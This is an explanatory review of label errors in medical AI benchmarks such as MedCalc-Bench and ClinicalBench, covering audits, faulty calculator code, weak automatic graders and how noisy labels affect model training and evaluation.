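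The new labels are not clearly better than the old ones. Before their meeting, the three doctors agreed poorly on the five-grade scale for osteoarthritis (a kappa of 0.18), and their grades were higher overall than those in the collection. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the apparent benefit of AI depended on which of two expert standards they used.

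## What audits of two published benchmarks found

MedCalc-Bench and ClinicalBench are public tests for medical LLMs, and programs produced most of the reference answers in both. Audits later found that many of these answers were wrong. On MedCalc-Bench, the errors made good models look worse than they were. On one part of ClinicalBench, a system got a perfect score although a physician judged none of its answers fully correct.

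### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that doctors use to work out medical scores. Nineteen add up points and 36 use an equation. The team gathered about 180,000 public patient descriptions, including case reports from journals, exam questions and invented cases. GPT-3.5, a weaker LLM than GPT-4, picked out descriptions that suited each calculator. GPT-4 then extracted the values the calculator needs, medical professionals verified and corrected them, and a script computed the answer. This produced 1,047 test cases and another 10,053 for training.

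This method produced test cases for only 34 of the calculators. Each of the other 21 has 20 invented notes, written by clinicians or generated from templates, so about 40% of the test cases are fictional. Most of the rest are published case reports. Errors in the original hospital records hardly matter here, because the model only has to calculate the score from the text. If a case report gives the wrong weight, the right answer is the score for that weight. The wrong labels must therefore come mostly from steps after the record was written, and Ye and colleagues give an example of each.

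GPT-3.5 sometimes matched a patient with an unsuitable question. One woman's blood sugar had fallen to 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, but the question asks for her sodium level corrected for high blood sugar. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, and the formula estimates the level without this effect:

141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392

The arithmetic is right, but the patient had no high blood sugar to correct for. A model gets no credit if it flags this instead of answering.

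The case in which GPT-4 apparently took hemoglobin for albumin is an extraction error. The patient was a man with a severe buildup of acid in his blood. The question asks for his anion gap, which is his sodium minus his chloride and bicarbonate, adjusted for albumin. The unadjusted gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is high, as one would expect. The adjustment should use his albumin, normally about 4 g/dL, but the note doesn't give it. GPT-4 used his hemoglobin of 17.1 instead:

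30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

The professionals who verified the values missed this, perhaps because the number 17.1 does appear in the note.

In the last example, a script miscalculated scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up points for a patient's eye movements, speech and body movements. The script counted one of the values twice. If a patient has 2 points for eyes, 2 for speech and 4 for movement, the total is 8, which indicates a severe brain injury. Counting the eye points twice makes it 10, which indicates a moderate one. Checking the extracted values can't reveal this kind of error, because all of them are correct.

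### An audit in three phases

Ye and colleagues first checked the existing labels with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM made by Google. They gave it the note, the question, the label and the values that GPT-4 had extracted, and it could search the web for the official scoring rule before assessing whether the label was right. They ran this check five times per label and counted a label as a likely error if Gemini marked it wrong at least four times. They found 279 likely errors among the 1,047 labels (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team chose seven of these cases from his own specialty and agreed that each label was wrong.

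The team then had Gemini recompute every answer from only the note and the question, so that the old label could not influence it. Gemini could look up rules, run code for the arithmetic, and answer "unknown" if the note lacked the information needed. The team accepted a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This produced 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and 66 were "unknown", a total of 286, or 27.3% of the test set. The team set aside the remaining 160 cases because the runs disagreed too much.

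Three physicians on the team recomputed 50 of the 286 disputed answers, one physician per case, in most cases without seeing either the original or the new label. The new labels matched the physician's answer in 37 cases (74%) and the original labels in 10 (20%). Both figures slightly overstate agreement, because a difference of one point counted as a match for whole-number scores below 20. On average, the original labels differed from the physician's answer by 73% of the mean of the two values, compared with 20% for the new labels.

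### How many of the labels are wrong

The 20% describes only disputed labels, and the team favored the largest disagreements when it chose the 50 cases. In 601 other cases, the original and the new label agreed to within 5%. If all of those are right, and the 50 cases are typical of the 286, the number of correct labels among the 887 is roughly:

original labels: 601 + 0.20 × 286 ≈ 658, or 74%

new labels: 601 + 0.74 × 286 ≈ 813, or 92%

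The original labels are therefore much better than 20% suggests, although a quarter of them would still be wrong.

Ye and colleagues present the 27% as a minimum because the 160 unresolved cases probably contain more errors. But that figure includes disputed cases in which the original label was right. If the physicians would have upheld the original label in 20% of all 286 disputed cases, about 229 labels are wrong, or 22% of the test set. The error rate would reach 27% only if there were another 57 errors among the unresolved cases and those where both labels agree. This is quite plausible, since the unresolved cases are hard, but 27% is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

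The vote of five runs is less reassuring than it may seem. It works well against random slips. If each run slipped in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the chance that at least four of five would slip on the same case is:

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05%

A wrong label would win the vote only if multiple runs gave the same wrong answer. But all five runs used the same model and the same instructions, so if Gemini misapplies a scoring rule once, it can do so in every run. The physicians' answers suggest that this happened, because they contradicted the new label in 13 of the 50 cases, even though the runs had agreed on it. For the same reason, the similar results of the first two phases (26.6% and 27.3%) only weakly confirm each other.

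In some of the 13, the physician may have been wrong, or there may be no single right answer. The physicians noted that many case reports follow a patient for weeks or months, but the question doesn't specify which day to score. Scoring rules also change. An older American guideline for converting opioid doses to equivalent doses of morphine multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. The current one multiplies them by 4.7, but some states still seem to follow the old rule. A daily dose of 80 mg of methadone is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the current one.

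### What the errors did to models' scores

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 cases. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new labels, which by then included the physicians' corrections.

Part of this gap comes from giving credit for "unknown". The original labels always contain an answer, so a model that correctly declines to give one is marked wrong. Among the new labels, 66 of 887 were "unknown" before the physicians' corrections, so this change could account for up to about 7 points. The new labels may also overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because Gemini produced nearly all of them and a tested model may get credit for sharing one of Gemini's mistakes. The physicians' answers would avoid this problem, but there are only 50 of them, all for disputed cases. The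 original labels clearly understated the models' accuracy, but the amount is less certain than the range of 16 to 23 points suggests.

The errors also matter for training. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on recomputed labels did better than one trained on the original labels.

### A smaller cleanup with a stricter test

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, found far fewer faulty cases. They reviewed the test set by hand, had a clinician recheck every questionable case, and removed 108 of the 1,048 cases they counted, about 10%. The difference from 27% is not surprising, because the team was looking for outdated or inconsistent cases and did not recompute every answer. A plausible label based on a faulty formula could easily pass review.

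Wang and colleagues also made the grading stricter. MedCalc-Bench grades only the final answer, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning. Under their method, an LLM judge checks the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer, and a model must get all four right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

This result is compatible with the finding that the benchmark understated models' accuracy, because a benchmark can fail correct answers when its labels are wrong and also pass badly reasoned answers when it ignores the reasoning. The 43.6% figure is also flawed, because the judge compares the model's extracted values with those GPT-4 extracted for the dataset, and a single mismatch fails the whole answer. Wherever GPT-4 extracted a wrong value and the cleanup missed it, a model that read the note correctly would fail.

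### Faults in the calculators' code

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* examines the scripts. Its sole author, with help from several LLMs, compared all 55 calculators with their published sources and wrote tests for them. The audit lists more than 20 faults, including the wrong constant for men in the kidney formula. The table shows four others.

| Calculator | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
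| Charlson index of chronic diseases | The script looks for "liver_diease" | No patient gets points for liver disease |
| APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care | Two parts of the code use different names for the same field | No patient gets points for chronic organ failure or a weakened immune system |
| Morphine equivalents | The factor for fentanyl patches is 0.13 instead of 2.4 | The dose comes out about 18 times too low |
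| Child-Pugh score for liver disease | The molecular weight of bilirubin is 548.66 instead of 584.66 | Converted bilirubin values are about 6% off |

The misspelled key shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. The data contain an entry called "liver_disease". The script looks up "liver_diease", finds nothing, and scores the patient as having no liver disease. It doesn't crash or print a warning, and the total is still plausible. But severe liver disease is worth three points on the Charlson index, and a model's answer has to match the label exactly, so a model that counts the points correctly is marked wrong.

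Some of the listed faults did not change labels and only made a script crash or display a formula incorrectly. A few of the corrections are open to debate. The audit replaces one version of MELD, a score for liver failure, with a newer one, which is an update but does not necessarily fix an error. For CURB-65, a pneumonia score, it raises a threshold for urea in the blood from "above 19" to "above 20" mg/dL. The published limit is 7 mmol/L, or about 19.6 mg/dL, so a patient at exactly 20 mg/dL should get the point but would lose it under the new rule. A dataset builder should therefore also check an auditor's corrections against the original publication.

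The audit also tested models on a later edition of the benchmark, MedCalc-Bench Verified, which has 1,100 test cases. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range LLM, got 902 right when its prompt included the calculator's formula and step-by-step instructions. GPT-5.2, a stronger LLM, then solved 140 of the remaining 198. Of the 58 cases that neither solved, the author attributed 29 to model mistakes and 19 to wrong labels or faulty grading, and could not decide on the other 10. The naming fault in APACHE II, which remained in this edition, accounted for 10 of the 19.

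Nineteen cases are less than 2% of the test, but the share of wrong labels in the Verified edition could be higher, because the author looked for them only where both models had failed. The formulas in the prompts also came from the benchmark's own code, so a model that followed a faulty formula could match a faulty label, which would then not be checked.

Adding the formulas to the prompt raised GLM-4.6V's score from 51.9% to 81.5%. A low score on MedCalc-Bench may therefore mean that the model misread the note, didn't remember a formula, or was marked against a wrong label.

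### What later editions changed

One of the benchmark's makers posted versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and began the Verified edition in December. According to Ye and colleagues, the release notes list repaired calculators and replacements for some clinical notes that did not suit their questions, but don't explain how the makers produced or checked the new labels, or what exactly "verified" means. Several sets of test cases are now in use under almost the same name.

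| Edition | Test cases | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, version 1.0 (2024) | 1,047 | None |
| Cleaned by Wang and colleagues | 940 | Faulty and outdated cases removed |
| Relabeled by Ye and colleagues | 887 | New labels, with "unknown" as a possible answer |
| Version 1.2 | 1,100 | Calculators repaired, about 70% of cases and labels replaced |
| Verified | 1,100 | Further revision of version 1.2 |

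The choice of edition can change a score more than the choice of model. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 54.4% on MedCalc-Bench, but did not name the edition. Ye and colleagues repeated the test and got 62.6% on version 1.0 and 80.5% on version 1.2. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic had reported 47.9%, scored 50.7% and 65.3%. Anthropic therefore probably used version 1.0. Differences in the prompt or the grading must also have affected the results, because Sonnet's version 1.0 score in the repeated test was 8 points higher than the one Anthropic reported.

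Sonnet's 18-point rise can't be attributed to better labels alone, because most of the cases in version 1.2 are different and may be easier. Separating the two effects would require grading the same answers to the same cases with both the old and the new labels, as Ye and colleagues did with their 887 cases.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites the audits as a reason to use a corrected release and to compare models only on the same version. But many published scores come from version 1.0 and are not comparable with scores from newer versions.

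### ClinicalBench: wrong answers about real hospital notes

The cases in MedCalc-Bench are mostly short texts written for publication or for the test itself. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) instead has 400 questions about the real hospital notes of 43 patients in MIMIC. The questions cover statements that are easy to misread, such as denied symptoms, relatives' illnesses, conditions that may be over, and drugs that changed between two hospital stays. A program used trigger phrases, much as ConText does, to extract facts from the notes, and an LLM turned those facts into reference answers. Stinard, an emergency physician, corrected 54 of the answers after a pilot and then audited 120 of the questions.

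In the audit, Stinard judged two answers to each question, one from an LLM that had not searched the patient's notes and one from EpiKG, a system that searches the notes and tracks negation, timing and relatives. Each time, Stinard also rated the reference answer. Of these 241 reference-answer ratings, which include one repeat, 44% were "fully correct". The results varied greatly between types of question.

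| Type of question | Reference answers fully correct | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between hospital stays | 0% | Drugs given only in the hospital counted as prescriptions for home |
| Past conditions | 37% | "History of heart failure" became "heart failure is resolved" |
| Uncertain statements | 40% | "Edema, likely due to noncompliance" became "edema is uncertain" |
| Current conditions | 43% | A relative's breast cancer became the patient's |

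Heart failure is usually permanent, so doctors who write "history of heart failure" generally mean the patient still has it. In the edema example, the doctor was sure the patient's legs were swollen and unsure only about the cause. Other reference answers treated a urinary catheter as a diagnosis, or treated a standard warning to call if a fever develops as a finding.

In a separate test, the program that classified the statements had labeled 89% of 189 mentions correctly, including all 28 that Stinard considered "historical". The heart failure error probably arose one step later, when something turned the correct label "historical" into the false answer "resolved", so measuring only the accuracy of the extraction would not have revealed it.

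The 44% is less precise than 241 ratings suggest, because nearly every question is counted twice. Counted by question, the result is slightly worse. Stinard decided to keep 45 of the 120 questions unchanged, correct the answers to 55 and replace 20. The audited questions were also not a proportional sample. Questions about negation make up more than a quarter of the benchmark, but Stinard audited only five of them. Weighting each question type by its share of the benchmark raises the overall figure only to 46%, though the figure for negation is very uncertain.

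### Wrong references and a poor automatic grader

ClinicalBench's automatic grader searches a model's answer for certain keywords. It agreed with Stinard on only 130 of 240 answers. It rejected 97 answers that Stinard accepted (false negatives) and accepted 13 that Stinard rejected. These counts can be worked out from the published percentages. Stinard traced 63% of the false negatives to wrong reference answers. But more than half of all the reference answers were defective, so many false negatives would have involved one even if the references had no influence on the grader.

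| | Reference fully correct | Reference defective |
|---|---|---|
| Grader agreed with Stinard | 68 (64%) | 62 (46%) |
| Grader too strict | 36 (34%) | 61 (46%) |
| Grader too lenient | 2 (2%) | 11 (8%) |
| Total | 106 | 134 |

The grader wrongly rejected 46% of answers when the reference answer was defective and 34% when it was correct, so better references would help, but most of the wrong rejections would remain. For questions about uncertainty, family history and conditional statements, the grader doesn't use the reference answer. It accepts any answer that contains a suitable keyword, such as "if" or "pending" for a conditional statement, so a defective reference can't cause a wrong rejection on these questions.

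Across the 120 questions, the grader scored both systems lower than Stinard did. EpiKG scored 55.0% with the grader and 62.5% with Stinard, and the LLM without the notes scored 10.8% with the grader and 27.5% with Stinard. But on the 15 audited questions about changes between hospital stays, the grader accepted all of EpiKG's answers, while Stinard judged none fully correct and about half partly correct. The reference answers to these questions were all wrong, and the grader only looked for matching drug names and words such as "added", without checking the comparison. EpiKG and the reference answers also relied on similar automatic extraction, so they may well have mixed up the same lists of drugs.

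### An audit by the benchmark's own author

Stinard wrote the questions, produced the reference answers, built EpiKG and carried out the audit. Stinard also founded a company that is exploring uses for EpiKG. During the audit, Stinard did not know which system had written which answer, but EpiKG's answers were often recognizable by their structure.

Two outside physicians reviewed 100 of the same answers. They found 61% to 64% of the references defective, compared with 56% in Stinard's audit, so the conflict of interest doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem. The three reviewers agreed much less about EpiKG, so the finding about the system is less well supported than the finding about the references. Stinard judged EpiKG correct 36 percentage points more often than the LLM without the notes. The difference was 30 points for the senior outside physician and 2 for the other, who was still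 in training.

All three physicians judged the reference answers against the notes, so if the notes contain errors, the share of answers that are true of the patients could be lower than 44%. By May 2026, Stinard had drafted corrections for 46 of the 55 answers but left them for a later release, so the published scores are still based on the uncorrected answers.

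## How errors in records and labels affect training

Scattered errors in training labels often do little harm, because a model learns patterns that many patients share. Errors that follow a rule form such a pattern, so the model learns them too. This difference helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. In the Dublin study of gestational diabetes, training on the uncorrected records made almost no difference. But Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on MedCalc-Bench's original labels did clearly worse than one trained on recomputed labels.

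### Random errors and the ranking of patients

Suppose that a hospital's records miss a share r1 of the women who have gestational diabetes and wrongly give the diagnosis to a share r0 of the women who don't. Suppose also that these rates are the same for all women, whatever their age, weight or blood results. If p is the true probability that a woman with certain features has the disease, a model trained on enough of these records will learn a different probability:

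learned probability = p × (1 − r1 − r0) + r0

If the diabetes team's list is correct, the Dublin records missed about 14% of the women who had the disease (r1, 564 of 3,952) and wrongly gave a diagnosis to about 2% of those who didn't (r0, 771 of 33,699). Among 1,000 women with the same features, half of whom have the disease, records with these error rates would contain 430 correct diagnoses and 10 false ones. A model trained on those 440 diagnoses would learn a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

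| True probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 86% |

As long as r1 and r0 add up to less than 1, the women stay in the same order, so a measure that depends only on the order, such as AUROC, stays the same. If the sum were exactly 1, the model would learn the same probability for everyone, and if it were above 1, the model would rank the healthiest women highest.

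The learned probabilities are no longer right, which matters if a hospital acts on them. A woman with a true risk of 55% is given a probability of 48.2%, so a program that flags everyone above 50% would miss her. A woman with a true risk of 0.5% is given 2.4%, nearly five times her true risk. If the hospital offered an extra test to everyone above 2%, almost every woman would qualify. A team that knows both error rates, r0 and r1, can recover the true probability by subtracting r0 from the learned one and dividing the result by 1 − r1 − r0.

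Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of the formula in which error rates can differ from patient to patient. They also show that some errors that depend on the patient can leave the ranking unchanged. Roughly, this happens if errors are most common among borderline patients and become rarer as the diagnosis gets clearer in either direction. This may partly explain why training on the Dublin records worked so well, since the false diagnoses there were mostly in women whose predicted risk was fairly high.

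These results assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier proof that some common ways of training simple linear models can produce models no better than guessing, even when the errors are purely random. With limited data, random errors also make real differences harder to detect. At the Dublin error rates, distinguishing a group with a true risk of 45% from one with 55% takes about 1.4 times as many patients as it would with correct labels. For risks of 1% and 2%, it takes about three times as many, because false positives then outnumber true ones. Large neural networks, unlike simple linear models, are flexible enough to memorize individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

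### Errors that follow a pattern

The model can rank patients in the wrong order when error rates differ between groups that it can tell apart. Suppose that staff miss 50% of earlier strokes in patients who need an interpreter and 14% in everyone else. In each group, they also wrongly record a stroke in 2% of patients who never had one. A patient who needs an interpreter and has a 50% probability of an earlier stroke gets a learned probability of 26%. A patient who doesn't need an interpreter and has a true probability of 30% gets 27.2% and ranks higher. The two error rates add up to less than 1 in both groups, but the model still learns to give patients who need an interpreter lower probabilities than other patients with the same true probability.

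If nothing in the data indicated who needed an interpreter, the model could learn only an average of the two error rates, and the damage would be closer to that of random errors. Deleting the language field may not be enough, because the patient's address or clinic can also indicate who needed an interpreter.

A wrong formula is even easier to learn, because it never varies. The script with the wrong constant for kidney function makes the label about a quarter too low for every man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL. A model trained on 10,000 men will largely average out any random typing errors in the labels, but it will learn the wrong constant more precisely with every man added. The model will then appear accurate on a test set made with the same script.

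The effect of a unit error depends on the model's inputs. Suppose one ward records weights in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, and a script uses them to compute kidney function labels with the Cockcroft-Gault formula. All of that ward's labels will be about 2.2 times the correct value. A model given the ward but not the weight may learn to overestimate kidney function for patients there. A model also given the wrong weight can learn the formula correctly, but its estimates for these patients will still be too high.

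### How a label becomes a reward

In the examples so far, training adjusts the model's prediction toward the label. Ye and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is commonly used to train LLMs to reason.

For each question, the model writes eight answers. An answer earns 0.1 points if a program can read it, and another 0.9 if it is close enough to the label, which for most scores means within 5%. The training program makes answers that earn more than the average of the eight more likely, and answers that earn less than the average less likely. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state.

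The 60-year-old man's kidney function is 53, but his faulty label is 39. Suppose six of the eight answers are 53, one is 39 and one is 70.

| Answer | How often | Reward minus average if the label is 53 | Reward minus average if the label is 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 6 | +0.225 | −0.113 |
| 39 | 1 | −0.675 | +0.788 |
| 70 | 1 | −0.675 | −0.113 |

Training with the faulty label makes the one answer that repeats the script's mistake much more likely. But if all eight answers had been 53, each would have received 0.1 points, the differences would all be zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the wrong label.

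### Two copies of one model

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small LLM that anyone can download, on the same 4,593 MedCalc-Bench training cases. They kept the instructions, case order and all settings identical. They based one copy's rewards on the original labels and the other's on labels that Gemini had recomputed.

On the 50 test cases that physicians had worked out themselves, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%. On the 887 test cases with recomputed labels, the scores were 62.6% and 71.4%, a gap of 8.7 points before rounding. The copy trained on the recomputed labels scored higher in all nine combinations of training settings that the team tried.

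The 13.5-point gap on the physicians' cases amounts to about seven questions out of 50. The team reports a margin of error of about 3 points either way, but this seems to reflect how much the scores varied during training. With 50 cases, the margin for a single score would be about 14 points. The original and recomputed labels also differed most on these cases, so the gap should be larger than on typical cases.

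The larger test set has a different weakness, because Gemini produced nearly all of its labels as well as the labels that trained the better copy. That copy may have gained some points by learning to reproduce Gemini's labeling patterns, including its mistakes. It could also learn when to decline to answer, because the recomputed labels were "unknown" in 5.7% of the training cases and 7.4% of the test cases. The original labels always contained an answer, so a copy trained on them was never rewarded for declining and would be marked wrong on nearly all of those test cases. This could account for much of the 8.7 points.

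Declining to answer can't explain the whole advantage. The copy trained on recomputed labels also did slightly better on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that always have an answer, and on two later editions of MedCalc-Bench. The average gain across the three was small, at 0.9 points, but it is based on about 150,000 answers, including those of the untrained model, and all six comparisons went in the same direction.

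The experiment is good evidence that these label errors harmed this model, but the team tested only one model, so it is unclear how much they would harm a larger one. A stronger model might be unaffected by more of the wrong labels because it rarely gives the answers they reward, or it might learn the faulty rules behind them faster.

### A dementia model that seemed immune to noise

*Dementia-R1* reports almost the opposite result. The model reads years of clinic notes and predicts whether a patient will have dementia. Its training has two stages, both using GRPO. In the first, the model learns to forecast scores on tests such as the Mini-Mental State Examination. Another LLM extracted these scores from the notes. In the second, the model learns to predict dementia itself.

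The clinician's check found that only 1.83% of the extracted scores were wrong. The researchers call the 11 errors random, but four had the same cause. The LLM matched an ambiguous abbreviation to the wrong scale. "GDS", for example, can mean the Global Deterioration Scale, which measures dementia, or the Geriatric Depression Scale. If some doctors regularly use "GDS" for the depression scale, their patients' labels will be wrong in the same way.

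To find out whether extraction errors matter, the researchers took 1,000 training examples and falsified the test scores in 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Each false score fell outside the range that earns a reward. After both stages of training, the AUROC for dementia was 0.795 without added errors and 0.790 with scores falsified in 70% of the examples.

The researchers attribute this to how GRPO handles implausible labels. If a patient's notes suggest a score of about 25 and the false label is 8, all eight of the model's answers will probably miss it, and the model learns nothing from that example. Consistent with this, the share of examples from which the model learned nothing rose from 71% without added errors to 84% at the highest error level.

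This is a plausible mechanism, but the test could hardly have detected much harm. The falsified scores affected only the first stage, and the dementia labels in the second stage were unchanged. The first stage also seems to have contributed little in this small version of the experiment. With the full training data, it raised the AUROC from 0.799 to 0.840. With 1,000 examples and no added errors, the final AUROC was 0.795, about the same as without any first stage. The comparison is rough because the noise test reports the best result, while the other figures are averages of five runs. If the first stage added nothing useful, errors in its labels couldn't make the final result worse.

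In MedCalc-Bench, by contrast, the wrong labels were for the same task on which Ye and colleagues tested the model. Many came from a faulty rule or a plausible misreading, so a model could sometimes reach the same wrong answer and be rewarded for it. The score also required an answer close to the right number, whereas AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases.

### Wrong labels that a model can reach

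Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model sometimes produces that answer and "inactive" if it never does. Active labels reward the model for mistakes, and even inactive ones reduce how much it learns because they waste training examples. In their experiment, a small LLM trained on 800 math problems improved its average score on six tests from 24.8% to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong and inactive, but only to 36.1% when 50% were.

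Errors do less harm if they change from one attempt to the next. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied training with a program that checks answers and sometimes makes random mistakes. They found that the direction of learning depends on 1 − r1 − r0, where r1 is the share of right answers that the program rejects and r0 is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The same quantity appears in the formula for yes-or-no labels. In their mathematical model, errors slow training without changing where it ends if the value is positive, but the trained model gets steadily worse if it is negative. Their experiments with an LLM that writes code showed the same turning point at zero.

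A wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time, so its errors aren't random in this sense. For the man with the faulty label, it rejects every answer of 53, so r1 is 1, and it accepts every answer of 39. The value for that question is negative if the model sometimes answers 39, even if 90% of the labels in the dataset are right. The model can then do well only if what it learns from the correct labels carries over to the questions with wrong ones. That is more likely if the wrong labels are scattered over many kinds of question than if one calculator is wrong throughout.

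Experiments outside medicine have produced conflicting results on how many wrong labels LLMs can tolerate in reinforcement learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports lower scores on math tests when 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong, and finds no safe level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's own most frequent wrong answer as the wrong label. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but did worse on problems about graphs when 50% were wrong. A Llama model learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. Dataset builders therefore can't assume that an error rate tolerable for one model or task will be tolerable for another.

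### Misspelled words in notes

Errors in a model's input can affect its training even when every label is right. Sarwar (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* with the notes of 35,774 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. The models used notes from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die. An LLM misspelled words, and a program removed spaces between words, until 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the words in each note were faulty.

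The models were little affected by error rates below about 10% and did worse above that, though the drop in AUROC was not large. Sarwar also tried the reverse, using an LLM to correct notes from Australian nursing homes in which about 7.5% of words were faulty. The corrections changed the AUROC for predicting falls and depression by only 0.002 to 0.004. However, the LLM left nearly half of the errors in place, so this was not a comparison with clean notes.

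Misspellings probably do so little harm because notes are repetitive. If "ventilator" appears five times and one is misspelled, a model that counts words still counts the other four. The most successful models in the study counted words.

The study did not test false facts, so the 10% limit doesn't apply to them. As with dictated notes, the share of faulty words is a poor measure of the harm they do. The study also treated the original MIMIC notes as free of errors. Their spelling may be roughly error-free, but the notes still contain any mistakes the clinicians made about their patients.

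### Small inconsistencies in diagnosis codes

In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) found much greater damage when they changed facts. They used the records of 6,794 people aged 55 or older in the All of Us database, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. They grouped earlier diagnoses into broad blocks, marked each block as present or absent, and used three kinds of model to predict dementia from these entries. They then switched 5% to 30% of the entries from present to absent or the reverse, leaving the dementia labels unchanged.

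All the models became less accurate as the errors increased, but the weight they gave to each diagnosis changed more. Without added errors, the most influential block in a logistic regression had a coefficient of 0.98, so it multiplied the odds of dementia by about 2.7. The coefficient fell to 0.366 (multiplying the odds by 1.4) when 5% of entries were switched at random, and to 0.101 (multiplying them by 1.1) when 10% were. At the 5% level, another block's coefficient fell from 0.826 to 0.047, while a third's fell only from 0.745 to 0.638.

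A likely reason for these steep falls is that most diagnoses are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a certain diagnosis. Switching 5% of the entries removes the diagnosis from fewer than one person on average and adds it to about 50 people who don't have it. Only about one in six of the people now marked with the diagnosis has it. If half of the 1,000 people had the diagnosis, about 95% of those marked after the same switching would have it.

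The experiment exaggerates the effect of "5% errors" in most real records. The blocks are numbered up to at least 175, so switching 5% of them would give a typical person eight or nine wrong entries, nearly all diagnoses the person never had. Real records more often omit a diagnosis than add a false one. Khademi and colleagues also tried two less random ways of adding errors and got similar results, but one of these methods only added false diagnoses.

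A smaller coefficient can be appropriate for prediction. If a code is right only one time in six, a model should give it little weight, as long as future records are equally unreliable. If a hospital later improves its coding, the model will give the code too little weight. Someone who uses the coefficients to find risk factors has a bigger problem, since a real cause of dementia may look irrelevant only because staff record it badly.

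### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some training methods reduce the harm from wrong labels without identifying them. Yang, Triendl and colleagues tested three such methods, all borrowed from image recognition, in their study of COVID-19. They trained a neural network on 22,737 emergency visits at one British hospital group, 1,182 of them labelled positive, and tested it on five sets of visits from four hospital groups.

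Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 for a positive patient and 0 for a negative one with less certain values, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so the network is less likely to memorize an odd case. It worked worst of the three methods. It adds doubt to every label, including the large majority that are right, and AUROC fell by up to 3% when 40% of the positive labels were wrong.

Mix-up creates artificial patients by blending the records of two real ones. For example, blending 70% of a positive patient at 39°C with 30% of a negative patient at 37°C gives a temperature of 38.4°C and a label of 0.7. The model never sees a wrong label on its own, so it has a harder time memorizing it. The method assumes that a patient halfway between two others has a risk roughly halfway between theirs. This assumption is doubtful when both very low and very high values of a blood test are dangerous.

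Neighbor consistency regularization uses the network to find the ten patients most similar to each patient. If the network's prediction for a patient differs from its predictions for those ten, training moves that prediction closer to theirs. A wrong negative label therefore has less influence when the patient resembles ten positive ones. Training the network in the ordinary way for about 30 rounds first helped, because it could then roughly identify similar patients.

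Mix-up and neighbor consistency performed about equally well, and combining them was slightly better. The researchers preferred neighbor consistency for medical use because it doesn't involve creating artificial patients. The table shows its average AUROC over the five test sets. Whenever the researchers added errors, they also made 0.5% of the negative labels wrong.

| Positive labels switched to negative | Ordinary training | With neighbor consistency |
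|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| 10% | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| 20% | 0.861 | 0.874 |
| 30% | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| 40% | 0.842 | 0.873 |

Ordinary training lost almost nothing at 10%, as expected from the formula for random errors. At 40%, the two error rates still add up to far less than 1, so the ranking would have stayed the same with unlimited data. But the network had only about 700 correct positive labels left, and it lost 3 points with ordinary training. Neighbor consistency recovered most of that loss, and its largest gain on a single test set was 3.7 points. It also helped in a second hospital database.

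The researchers switched labels at random, which suits this method. If an error affects a whole group of similar patients, a patient's ten neighbors will mostly have the same wrong label, and training will push the predictions for the few correctly labeled patients toward that label. The data also already contained an unknown number of real errors, since PCR tests miss some infections. That may be why neighbor consistency did slightly better even without added errors, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

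Another approach uses several imperfect labels for each patient. *WISTERIA* (2026) treats billing codes, rules for recognizing a disease and incomplete annotations as separate noisy signs of the patient's true condition, and learns from the disagreements between them. It reports better predictions than methods that take a single label as the truth, including at hospitals whose data was not used in training. The approach requires the sources to contain different errors, and they won't if they are all based on the same false note.

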